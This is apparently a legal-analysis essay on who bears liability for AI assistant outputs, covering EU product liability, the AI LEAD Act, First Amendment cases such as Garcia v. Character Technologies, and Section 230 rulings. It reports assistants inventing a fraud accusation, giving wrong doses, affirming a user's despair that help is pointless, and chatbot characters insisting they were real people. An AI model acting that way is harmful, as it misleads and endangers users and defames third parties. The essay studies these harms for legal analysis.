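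The text of the new directive better supports the injured parent, though a developer could argue that a wrong dose is bad information too, and therefore excluded. The directive's examples of excluded information are finished files, while software counts as a product because it can cause damage "through its execution." An assistant's answer is generated only when the program runs. No court has yet ruled on this point under the directive.

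The directive also limits the kinds of harm for which people can recover:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Yes |
| Damage to psychological health | Yes, if medically recognized |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of data | Yes, unless the data are used for professional purposes |
| Financial loss alone, invasion of privacy, discrimination | No |

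The family of the sick child could therefore claim, and so could the user in the long conversation if doctors recognized the damage to his psychological health. The roofer would have to use national defamation or data protection law instead, because harm to reputation is not on the list of recoverable damage.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defense for some products. The defense would be little help in a case about wrong doses, because OpenAI lists them as a known risk. If a hardware chain builds its own assistant on another company's defective model, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Neither company can use its terms of service to avoid this liability.

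### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on September 29, 2025. The bill would classify every AI system as a product under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product, and strictly liable for selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

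The bill's definition of "design" suits language models unusually well because it includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. To prove a design defect, a plaintiff would usually have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." The developer would not have to warn adults about obvious dangers, but courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.

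A deploying company would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system, or if it deliberately misused the system and caused harm. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The hardware chain would therefore have reason to ask about the developer's finances as well as the developer's safety tests.

Unlike the European directive, the bill would cover financial and reputational injury, so the roofer could sue over the fraud accusation. That coverage is constitutionally doubtful, because strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, which defamation law requires. The bill's findings state that it works "without implicating expressive speech," but Congress can't settle a First Amendment question with a legislative finding.

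Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill and another of Hawley's would together set back American AI and the economy. An article in the National Law Review questions whether it is fair to let people sue over harms that occurred before the bill became law. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

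The Senate has made little visible progress on the bill. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* showed it in committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a separate measure, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

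## Does an answer that no person wrote have a speaker?

Even if Congress declared every assistant a product, judges would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the text assistants produce. The editorial and product positions first differ on whether speech, in the constitutional sense, requires a person who chose the message. No person chose the sentence that accuses the roofer of fraud. If speech requires that choice, a state could restrict the sentence about as freely as it regulates faulty heaters. If having a reader is enough, or if the developer's earlier decisions count as the choice, any restriction would have to satisfy the First Amendment. The carriage position faces the same question, because a carrier delivers someone else's message and no one else wrote the accusation.

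### Justice Barrett's hypotheticals

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court majority, which treated the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube as expression, but she wrote separately to ask how much human judgment remains when software selects the content. Two federal judges have since drawn on a few paragraphs of her opinion.

Barrett first considered people at a platform who decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and create an algorithm to help find and delete them. In her view, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting without a person involved, because it carries out a choice that people made. She suggested that the answer might be different for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Finally, she imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful"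 content and leave a large language model to work out what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then chosen to reject a particular point of view, but she didn't answer. She wrote only that technology may weaken the connection between what a platform does and its people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

Barrett's concurrence doesn't bind lower courts, but it matters more than most because she was one of the five justices who joined the majority opinion in full (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). If she concluded that an AI tool's decisions were not its owner's, Kagan's reasoning might lose its majority in the next case.

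Her examples concern software that sorts other people's posts, while an assistant writes new text. But a single assistant can do something similar to each of them. When Claude follows Anthropic's prompt and declines to give doses for illegal drugs, it carries out a decision that people made. When an assistant picks up the tone a user seems to enjoy, it resembles the feed that gives people what they like. When a user asks for a joke about a religious group, the model has to work out whether the joke would be hateful, with nobody at the company watching.

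Barrett also observed that foreign corporations located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so foreign control of a platform might matter. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek may therefore have no speech rights in its assistant's answers. Its American users would still have their own First Amendment rights, as the readers in *Lamont* did.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team, and the therapist who treated him did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued the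 app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier built a similar model.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept these allegations as true when she ruled on the motions to dismiss. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, relying on users' right to receive the characters' messages.

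Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. A party normally can't litigate on behalf of others, but courts often make an exception for sellers. She cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer vendor sued on behalf of young male customers to challenge an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

The company still had to show that there was speech for them to receive. It compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that the issue was *how* the app resembled those things, and that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She reasoned that speech is expressive, then turned to Barrett's concurrence and found the app's output closer to the model left to determine what is hateful than to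 the filter that carries out a human choice. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.

Conway declined to end the lawsuit at its outset on an unsettled point of law. Many accounts of the case wrongly report that she held chatbot output to be unprotected. Had the parties not settled in January 2026, the defendants could have raised the First Amendment again at summary judgment, with evidence about how the company had trained its model.

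Conway's reasoning also has a gap. The company had invoked the rights of listeners, but she answered with a passage about whether a human speaker had made a choice. If a listener's interest is enough by itself to protect the words, it doesn't matter whether anyone chose them. She seems to have assumed that a right to receive speech requires a speaker, but she did not argue for that assumption.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticizes the ruling more bluntly in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the court should have asked who was speaking. He suspects the company avoided that question on purpose. Claiming to be the publisher of the characters' messages would have strengthened its First Amendment defense but weakened its position in any future libel suit. He also faults Conway for passing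 over a recent Illinois decision that rejected claims about addiction to the game platform Roblox, partly on First Amendment grounds.

Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the case, takes the opposite view in the Columbia Journalism Review. She distinguishes words from speech and says only speech deserves protection. She has a point, since a phone's autocomplete can string together words that nobody has yet decided to say. But Goldman is right that the dispute is about who, if anyone, is speaking.

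Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects rather than its ideas. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. She drew on a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a person hit by a driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. That claim did not concern any idea the app expressed.

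She also found that the company owed a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent the suicide of someone outside its custody or control, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who is in a position to control that risk. On the facts alleged, the company met both conditions by releasing the app. The family in the long conversation could make the same argument in Florida.

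| Claim | Outcome in May 2025 | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Continued | Some alleged defects were in the app, apart from its ideas |
| Negligence | Continued | The release created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulating sexual activity online before a child under 16 | Continued | Neither side had argued in enough detail whether the conversations qualified |
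| Deceptive trade practices | Continued | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | It was too early to say that access to the app was fair payment for the boy's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no offensive physical contact, the conduct was not directed at Garcia, and she was not present |

The claims against Google also survived, because Garcia alleged that the company had supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped distribute a defective product.

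### Arguments that nobody is speaking

Legal scholars had already developed the idea behind Conway's doubts. Lawfare calls it the "no-speech position." In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers each possible speaker and rejects them all.

He rejects the model as the speaker because the Constitution gives it no rights, a point Conway made about chatbots in a footnote. He argues that the developer isn't the speaker either, because it builds the model to be able to express almost anything, including ideas its staff have never considered and opinions they would reject. His example is the question "What is your favorite number?", which has infinitely many possible answers. Users ask questions to get something they hadn't thought of, so the answer is no more their speech than a friend's reply would be. Finally, he argues that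 a corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so it has no such rights in the answer if none of them is speaking.

Salib's conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He thinks the First Amendment still covers AI output indirectly, because people have an interest in listening to it and use it as a tool for their own speech. Courts review laws that burden listening or tools for speech under intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard. Legislatures would therefore have wide but not unlimited room to write safety rules.

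Salib's weakest reason for saying that an assistant's outputs are not its developer's speech is that the assistant can produce such a wide range of them. Boston's parade organizers in *Hurley*, the case FIRE relied on in *Garcia*, won even though they had no particular message. Kagan wrote in *Moody* that conveying everything except a few categories is as much an editorial choice as conveying only those categories. Salib also compares developers to parents, who are not the speakers of their children's words, but developers choose all the text a model is trained on, rank thousands of its outputs and sell the result, which parents can't do with a child.

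Salib's argument about control is much better. Unlike a parade organizer, who can look at a banner before letting its owners march, a developer can't look at an answer before the model writes it. Salib notes that nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers well enough to predict what it will produce.

Austin and Levy (2025) argue in *Speech Certainty* that this lack of foresight matters constitutionally. Under their test, something is a person's speech only if the speaker can identify it with certainty at the moment of speaking. A speaker may choose words badly or be misunderstood, but still knows which words came out. Austin and Levy find this requirement in the founding-era meaning of "speech" and in modern cases on editing. They say nobody had to state it before because all speech used to meet it.

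Traditional software passes their test, even when it works with probabilities, because a programmer writes the rules it follows. They object to machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from examples. Those rules yield only probabilities, so some results will always be ones the company did not intend, and the company can't know in advance which. On this test, neither the sentence about the roofer nor a correct answer to the same question is anyone's speech.

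The test is hard to reconcile with *Moody*. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021, or about three every second. No person could have known what each decision was as it happened, yet the majority treated Facebook's use of its standards as expressive. Austin and Levy answer that the Court had an undeveloped record, and they hope lower courts will examine the software more closely. But their test would remove protection even from Barrett's easy case if the filter had learned its rules from examples.

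This test would also give governments wide freedom to restrict what machines write. Suppose an artist exhibits a machine that has learned to write verse, and a state bans any verse that criticizes the governor. Under the test, the verse isn't the artist's speech because the artist can't know the next line. Most people would still regard the ban as censorship.

Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, offers a simpler rule. He argues that output shouldn't have protection at the moment of generation because it isn't human, and that the Supreme Court has never protected nonhuman speech without some connection to a user or receiver. That exception is large, because an assistant's answer usually reaches a user within seconds. From then on, Moses's rule may give much the same result as the listener's right.

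Volokh and colleagues argue that people's right to hear speech is not limited to what humans compose. They cite the law professor Jane Bambauer for the view that listeners have free speech interests of their own. They respond to John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who believe them by saying that the law also protects the devil's advocate, and that an impartial summary may be valuable whether a human or an algorithm prepares it. The devil's advocate is an imperfect comparison, because that person doesn't believe the argument but still chose it. Their comparison with filming the police works better, since no one composes what a camera captures.

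Salib's position is closer to that of Volokh and colleagues than their papers' titles suggest. Both would let users challenge a law against AI answers about abortion, and they disagree mainly about how strictly a court should review that law. The developer's own speech claim is weaker, since even Volokh and colleagues have doubts about it.

Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts settle that claim with evidence of how much of the training data humans wrote, whether anyone could trace an output to human sources, and how far a person's prompt shaped it. He thinks the outputs of current chatbots are still linked to humans. This evidence is worth having, but it may not identify a speaker, because every English sentence draws on language that other people have used. A judge could know that people wrote most of the text behind the fraud accusation without knowing which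 of them accused the roofer.

### California's limits on personalized feeds

In August 2026 a federal judge ruled on an algorithm much like Barrett's example of one that gives users what they like. A 2024 California law, SB 976, bars platforms from knowingly giving minors a feed selected using information about them or their devices unless a parent consents. The trade group NetChoice challenged the law first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them, so each company would have to bring evidence about its own feed. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then sued separately.

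Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), refused to block the law. He described how each feed comes together in stages. The platform first removes or demotes posts that break its community standards. It then ranks what remains. Meta's models estimate the probability that a particular user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and the system combines the estimates into one score. A simplified version, with weights that the company sets, would be

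score = a × P(like) + b × P(comment) + c × P(video completion)

The companies said the resulting feed carries a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting." Davila disagreed, calling the feed a mirror that shows users their own apparent interests. He wrote that executives' liking for cats isn't why a platform shows someone a run of cat videos, and that they may have no opinion of cats at all.

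The companies pointed out that employees had designed the system and set its goals. Davila answered that human involvement can't make an inexpressive message expressive, and that deciding to maximize engagement expresses nothing. Adopting an argument from the state's side at the hearing, he reasoned that a company that promises to show people "whatever is interesting" hasn't yet decided what counts as interesting, and that editorial judgment consists in making that decision. On this view, a company makes the decision itself when it bans nudity, but leaves it to software when it relies on predicted clicks.

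He therefore protected the community standards but not the personalization. People wrote the standards, which express moral judgments about hate speech or voter suppression, and the California law leaves platforms free to enforce them. He also rejected the argument based on users' right to receive information, because minors can still search for the same videos.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that more evidence could change the outcome. Later that month he declined to suspend enforcement while the companies appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) criticizes the decision for making it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*,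 Mackey (2026) describes EFF's argument that the law violates teenagers' own rights.

The law won't reach most assistants directly, because it covers feeds of media that users made or shared. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), nevertheless warns companies that features generating new content could lose First Amendment protection. Davila's reasoning threatens part of the developer's argument. If designing a system and choosing its goals don't amount to expression, a developer gains little by showing that its employees picked the training data and told the model to be helpful, unless it can also show that someone at the company chose a message for the model to express.

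His image of a mirror fits some outputs better than others. Nothing in the homeowner's history called for a false conviction, so the fraud accusation reflects nobody's preferences. The image fits the long conversation much better, because an assistant that comes to share a user's despair may be giving him the agreement that its training rewarded. A state could cite Davila with some confidence if it restricted features for minors such as memory of earlier conversations, or replies tuned to keep them talking. It would have more difficulty regulating the replies themselves because, unlike a list of cat videos, a sentence telling someone that help is pointless plainly asserts something.

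Davila's reply to the users is also weaker for assistants. A teenager who loses a personalized feed can still search for the videos, but if a state bans an assistant's answer to a particular question, that answer may not exist anywhere else.

### Whether written rules supply the choice

A developer's best response to these rulings is to present its behavior rules. Kagan and Davila both treated detailed written standards as expressive choices, so the developer would argue that its assistant, in Barrett's terms, carries out human decisions.

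Community standards are easier to apply, however, because they remove posts that other people have already written. Behavior rules have to shape sentences that don't exist yet, and a rule against hateful content leaves the model an enormous number of permitted sentences to choose from. The model also has to interpret the rule. OpenAI's instruction to avoid hateful content about protected groups is very close to Barrett's AI tool, since in both cases a language model decides what is hateful. Anthropic's constitution is even further removed from the final answer, because a model already interprets it during training, before any user asks a question.

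A rule that defines hateful content and works through fifty borderline examples leaves less to the model than a single adjective does. A court could ask whether someone at the company, given the rules and the user's question, could have predicted the substance of the answer. If so, the answer carries out a human choice even though no human picked the words. A refusal to give doses for illegal drugs easily meets this test. An answer that sets out both sides of the abortion debate because the rules require it usually does too. General instructions to be helpful or kind would seldom be enough.

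The fraud accusation and the wrong dose both fail the test, because anyone would have predicted the opposite from the rules. The repeated claim is a mixed case. The assistant followed a policy of summarizing sources faithfully and linking to them, which any newspaper would recognize as an editorial practice, but nobody at the company chose to repeat this allegation about this roofer. In the long conversation, the developer may have chosen the warm tone without choosing the conclusion that help was pointless.

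The strongest claim to be the speaker may belong to someone who builds a much narrower assistant. Volokh and colleagues think a model may well be a conduit for the ideas of small groups and individuals who carefully craft its output to reflect their own views. A church could rent a general-purpose model and instruct it to answer only from the church's teachings. The church would be the deploying company, and it would have chosen the message even though it never saw the sentences. Volokh and colleagues warn that sorting cases by the degree of human involvement would draw courts into murky, fact-specific disputes. They are probably right, because the church's assistant and a hardware chain's could run on the same model and give the same answer about divorce, but only the church's answer would clearly have a speaker.

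## Is the answer the company's own words or someone else's?

If the church is the speaker and its assistant falsely accused a former treasurer of theft, the accusation would be the church's own statement. The church would then lose the strongest defense that American law gives online services. Section 230, which Congress passed after the *Prodigy* ruling, protects a service only from liability for information that somebody else provided. A developer that calls its assistant's output editorial speech runs the same risk, because evidence that the output is its own expression makes it harder to argue that somebody else provided the information.

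### The three elements of Section 230

To win under the statute's main provision, a company has to show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the plaintiff's claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information came from "another information content provider."

In the roofer's case, the developer would have little trouble with most of this. An online assistant is an interactive computer service, as nearly every website and app is, and a libel suit treats the defendant as a publisher almost by definition. The parties would dispute who provided the information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reprints the statutory definition, under which a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible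 for the same sentence, so a company that helped write it can't claim immunity by blaming the other.

Courts don't read "in part" literally, because that would leave almost nobody immune, since every website does something to the material it displays. They use the material contribution test, under which a service loses immunity if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit set out the test in a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a service that matched people looking for shared housing. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site was not immune for those questions and answers, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but that it was immune for whatever users typed into an open comments box.

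Judge Alex Kozinski illustrated the test with two edits. A website keeps its immunity if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel. An assistant that turns "a customer accused him of fraud" into "he committed fraud" has made the second kind of edit. Nobody at the company chose that edit, but the statutory definition doesn't require anyone to have chosen it.

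### Recommending other people's posts

Before assistants became common, courts addressed this question mainly in cases about algorithmic amplification, a platform's automated choice to recommend or rank content that others made. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook's software had steered Hamas's posts toward people likely to be interested in them. The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook, reasoning that publishers have always matched material with readers, and that doing so by algorithm doesn't make the material the publisher's own. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it adds its own message that the user would like that person or group.

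The Ninth Circuit sided with platforms in two similar cases, *Dyroff* and *Gonzalez v. Google*. Brookings' *The Supreme Court and social media platform liability* points out that all three appellate decisions protected recommendations. Of the nine judges, however, five accepted the immunity, three rejected it, and one thought only that precedent required it.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear *Gonzalez*, a suit by the family of an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015. The family complained that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In May 2023 the Court decided a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, about an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. It held unanimously that platforms had not aided and abetted that attack by hosting Islamic State content and running it through algorithms that treated it like any other content. The *Gonzalez* claims seemed to fail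 for the same reason, so the Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

The Third Circuit then broke with the earlier decisions in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her personalized feed. The court relied on *Moody*, which the Supreme Court had decided that summer. It reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. The statute protects platforms only from liability for someone else's speech.

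In a footnote, the Third Circuit suggested that the result might have been different if Anderson had found the video by searching for it. That distinction would help AI developers, because assistants usually respond to users' requests. An assistant that quotes a page in reply to a question is more like TikTok's search box than its feed.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Dylann Roof murdered the plaintiff's father, a pastor, and eight other people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize Roof by showing him white supremacist material. The majority compared ranking posts to choosing which articles go on a newspaper's front page, which publishers routinely do with other people's work. It held that Section 230 barred her claims.

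Judges have continued to disagree since. Calvert's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (2026) describes concurring opinions from April 2026 in which two Ninth Circuit judges, Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson, favored a narrower immunity based on the traditional meaning of "publisher". New York's highest court took up the question in a case over the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) records a friend-of-the-court brief filed in that case in July 2026.

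### Holding both protections, or neither

Calvert thinks *Anderson* confuses two bodies of law. He argues that a right to arrange other people's posts doesn't turn any single post into the platform's speech. A newspaper exercises editorial judgment when it prints a reader's letter, but the reader still wrote the letter. The history of the statute also supports Calvert, because treating every choice as the platform's own speech would largely restore the *Prodigy* ruling. The Third Circuit's reasoning works better for what a platform adds, such as the suggestions that troubled Katzmann.

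A lower New York appeals court went further than Calvert when it ordered the dismissal of the Buffalo claims in 2025. It described the platforms' position as "heads I win, tails you lose." Section 230 protects the platforms if recommendations are other people's information, and the First Amendment protects them if recommendations are their own expression. The majority thought the platforms had both protections.

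Section 230 is the stronger defense, though. The First Amendment allows some libel suits, while under Section 230 the company wins even if the plaintiff could prove every element of libel. A developer that has only the First Amendment defense could lose to the roofer.

A court can also deny a company both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection. In August 2026, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let the state sue over features such as endless scrolling. Nevada's highest court had held that Section 230 did not cover these features because they were Meta's own design choices, and that the First Amendment did not protect them because they were not expressive enough. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta called each conclusion wrong and added that "both cannot be right." It also said that appellate courts were split eight to four on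 the scope of the statute, with Nevada in the minority.

Logically, both can be right, because a company may be responsible for something that expresses nothing. If an app overheated people's phones, nobody else would have provided the fault, and the fault would not be a message. It is harder to decide whether a particular feature belongs in that class, and Meta's petition is stronger when it argues that decisions about how to present posts are editorial.

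It is much harder to claim both First Amendment and Section 230 protection for generated text. A platform can claim the selection of posts as its own speech and attribute the posts to its users, but the fraud accusation didn't come from a user's post. A developer could rely on listeners' First Amendment rights instead of claiming to be the author, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. That might help with the First Amendment, but not with Section 230, because the developer would still have to identify someone else who provided the words. If a court also shared Judge Conway's doubts about whether a model's words are speech, the developer would have neither defense.

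A group of affiliated companies can carry other people's content and produce its own on the same screen. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, describes users of the social network X who see a wartime video that may be fake and ask Grok, X's affiliated assistant, whether it is real. The video is information from a user, but Grok's verdict is much harder to attribute to one.

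### Two suits over scam advertisements

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in Northern California, drew this distinction in two rulings about similar frauds.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a stock and then sell their own shares to the people they persuaded. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led the victims to WhatsApp groups, where the scammers urged them to buy a Chinese penny stock that became nearly worthless. In one advertisement, a well-known Bank of America strategist appeared to offer free training that would bring daily returns of 30 to 40 percent.

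According to the complaint, the scammers used three of Meta's advertising tools. One chose the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would perform best. Another combined pictures, videos and text in different ways. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The scammers allegedly produced at least 86 versions of the advertisements featuring the strategist.

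Meta said that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided all the offending content. In response, Judge Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist had told Meta's Advantage+ Creative that he wanted to ask people whether they were interested in weekly returns of 10 percent. The tool produced some advertisements with that question and others with lines he had not suggested, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system." Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

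In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified fraudulent advertisements. Seeborg dismissed their claims. He wrote that Meta's tools may well have helped the fraud succeed, but that the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements and the tools for spreading them were content-neutral. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the two rulings and suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 may cover a model that repeats material word for word from its index or its user, but not one that outputs something new.

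On that reading, a user's prompt corresponds to the scammers' instructions. In the long conversation, the user expressed despair, and the assistant wrote the sentences telling him that help was pointless. Those sentences would be the developer's information even though the user had set the theme.

*Bouck* is less convincing where Seeborg cites with approval an earlier case in which optimizing an advertisement's appearance was enough to defeat immunity. A better layout can make a lie more effective, but it doesn't make the statement false, so it is hard to see how optimizing the layout passes Kozinski's test. This reasoning also fits poorly with *Suddeth*, where Meta had helped the lie reach people. The generated copy is a sounder basis for the ruling. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, nevertheless warns that the decision should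 worry "a lot of boardrooms."

Seeborg also thought a jury could find that Meta knew about the fraud, because the advertisements were absurd on their face and had passed its review. Meta replied that software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg called this "confounding," since Meta had chosen to use software. He was criticized on Eric Goldman's blog for deciding so quickly when a machine can be said to know something, and on Tushnet's blog for penalizing Meta for having automated review when it could have had no review at all. A developer whose safety filter scans an output and lets it through would face the same argument.

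But on June 11 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal statute that bars many state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by alleging that Meta helped write the advertisements. That allegation made the suit depend on Meta's own false statements, which made it a securities case. Another judge dismissed two related suits on the same ground in July. The statute wouldn't bar the roofer's suit, because he isn't suing over a stock purchase. But the Section 230 ruling remains one trial judge's view of allegations that were never proved.

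Early rulings of this kind became more important in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will have to fight long lawsuits before they can appeal. A developer in California could spend years in litigation before an appeals court decided whether a summary was the developer's own words.

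### The argument for protecting summaries

At the oral argument in *Gonzalez* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch brought up AI unprompted. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes him as saying that AI generates poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting." He suggested that Section 230 does not protect such content. His remark has no legal force, but he took its verbs from the statute, which defines an interactive computer service to include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." The same list includes searching, reorganizing and translating content.

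That list is the best starting point for a developer whose assistant summarizes web pages. Congress expected the services it was protecting to digest other people's material, and an accurate summary is a digest. The reference to translation is especially helpful because a translation consists entirely of new words. If a service can translate a defamatory article and remain immune, new wording alone can't destroy immunity.

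Two appellate decisions about Google support the argument that an AI assistant's answer is someone else's words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name and found a preview that ran it together with the words "indecency with a child," which came from a different case listed on the same page. The Sixth Circuit held Google immune, although its software had chosen which fragments to put side by side. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), Google had turned false or vague locations from fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. The D.C. Circuit held that the pins were still the locksmiths' information.

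The weakness of the statutory argument is that the list describes what kind of business can claim immunity but doesn't settle whose information a digest is. A newspaper's website is also an interactive computer service, yet the newspaper is liable for its own articles. Still, it would be odd for Congress to name digesting as something a protected service does and then leave the service liable for every faithful digest.

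The developer has the stronger argument about the repeated claim. The material contribution test depends on who added the falsehood, and here the false claim of a conviction came from the news page and the assistant reported it accurately. The developer's argument would be stronger still if the assistant explicitly attributed the claim to the page.

The fraud accusation is different because no page contains it. A developer could argue that everything a model writes derives from text that other people provided. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot published it. The article cites Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses libel. Reason, generally friendly to Section 230, likewise treats the chatbot as the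 speaker. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has also said it was not meant to cover what a chatbot generates.

The roofer would find it difficult to prove that the accusation never appeared anywhere, and can't search the developer's training data. But immunity is a defense, so a court could reasonably expect the developer to identify who supposedly provided the accusation.

### The Munich injunction

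German courts have had to decide whose words a summary contains without an equivalent of Section 230 to rely on. German law distinguishes a direct disturber, whose own conduct injures someone, from an indirect one, who contributes to an injury that another person causes. Since a 2018 Federal Court of Justice decision, search engines have counted as indirect disturbers for the pages they list, so they have to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual.

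In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam," which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, began with "Yes." It described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

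The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later produced much the same text.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court granted the publisher and a subsidiary an injunction against Google, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). It held Google liable as a direct disturber. The court treated the overview differently from a list of links mainly because the overview made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google's AI had also answered in its own words and under its own headings. The court further reasoned that Google controls the algorithms and can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them. The judges added that people need search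 engines to find anything online but can manage without AI Overviews.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because a reader could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a front-page headline that many people read without turning to the article. They added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check every link.

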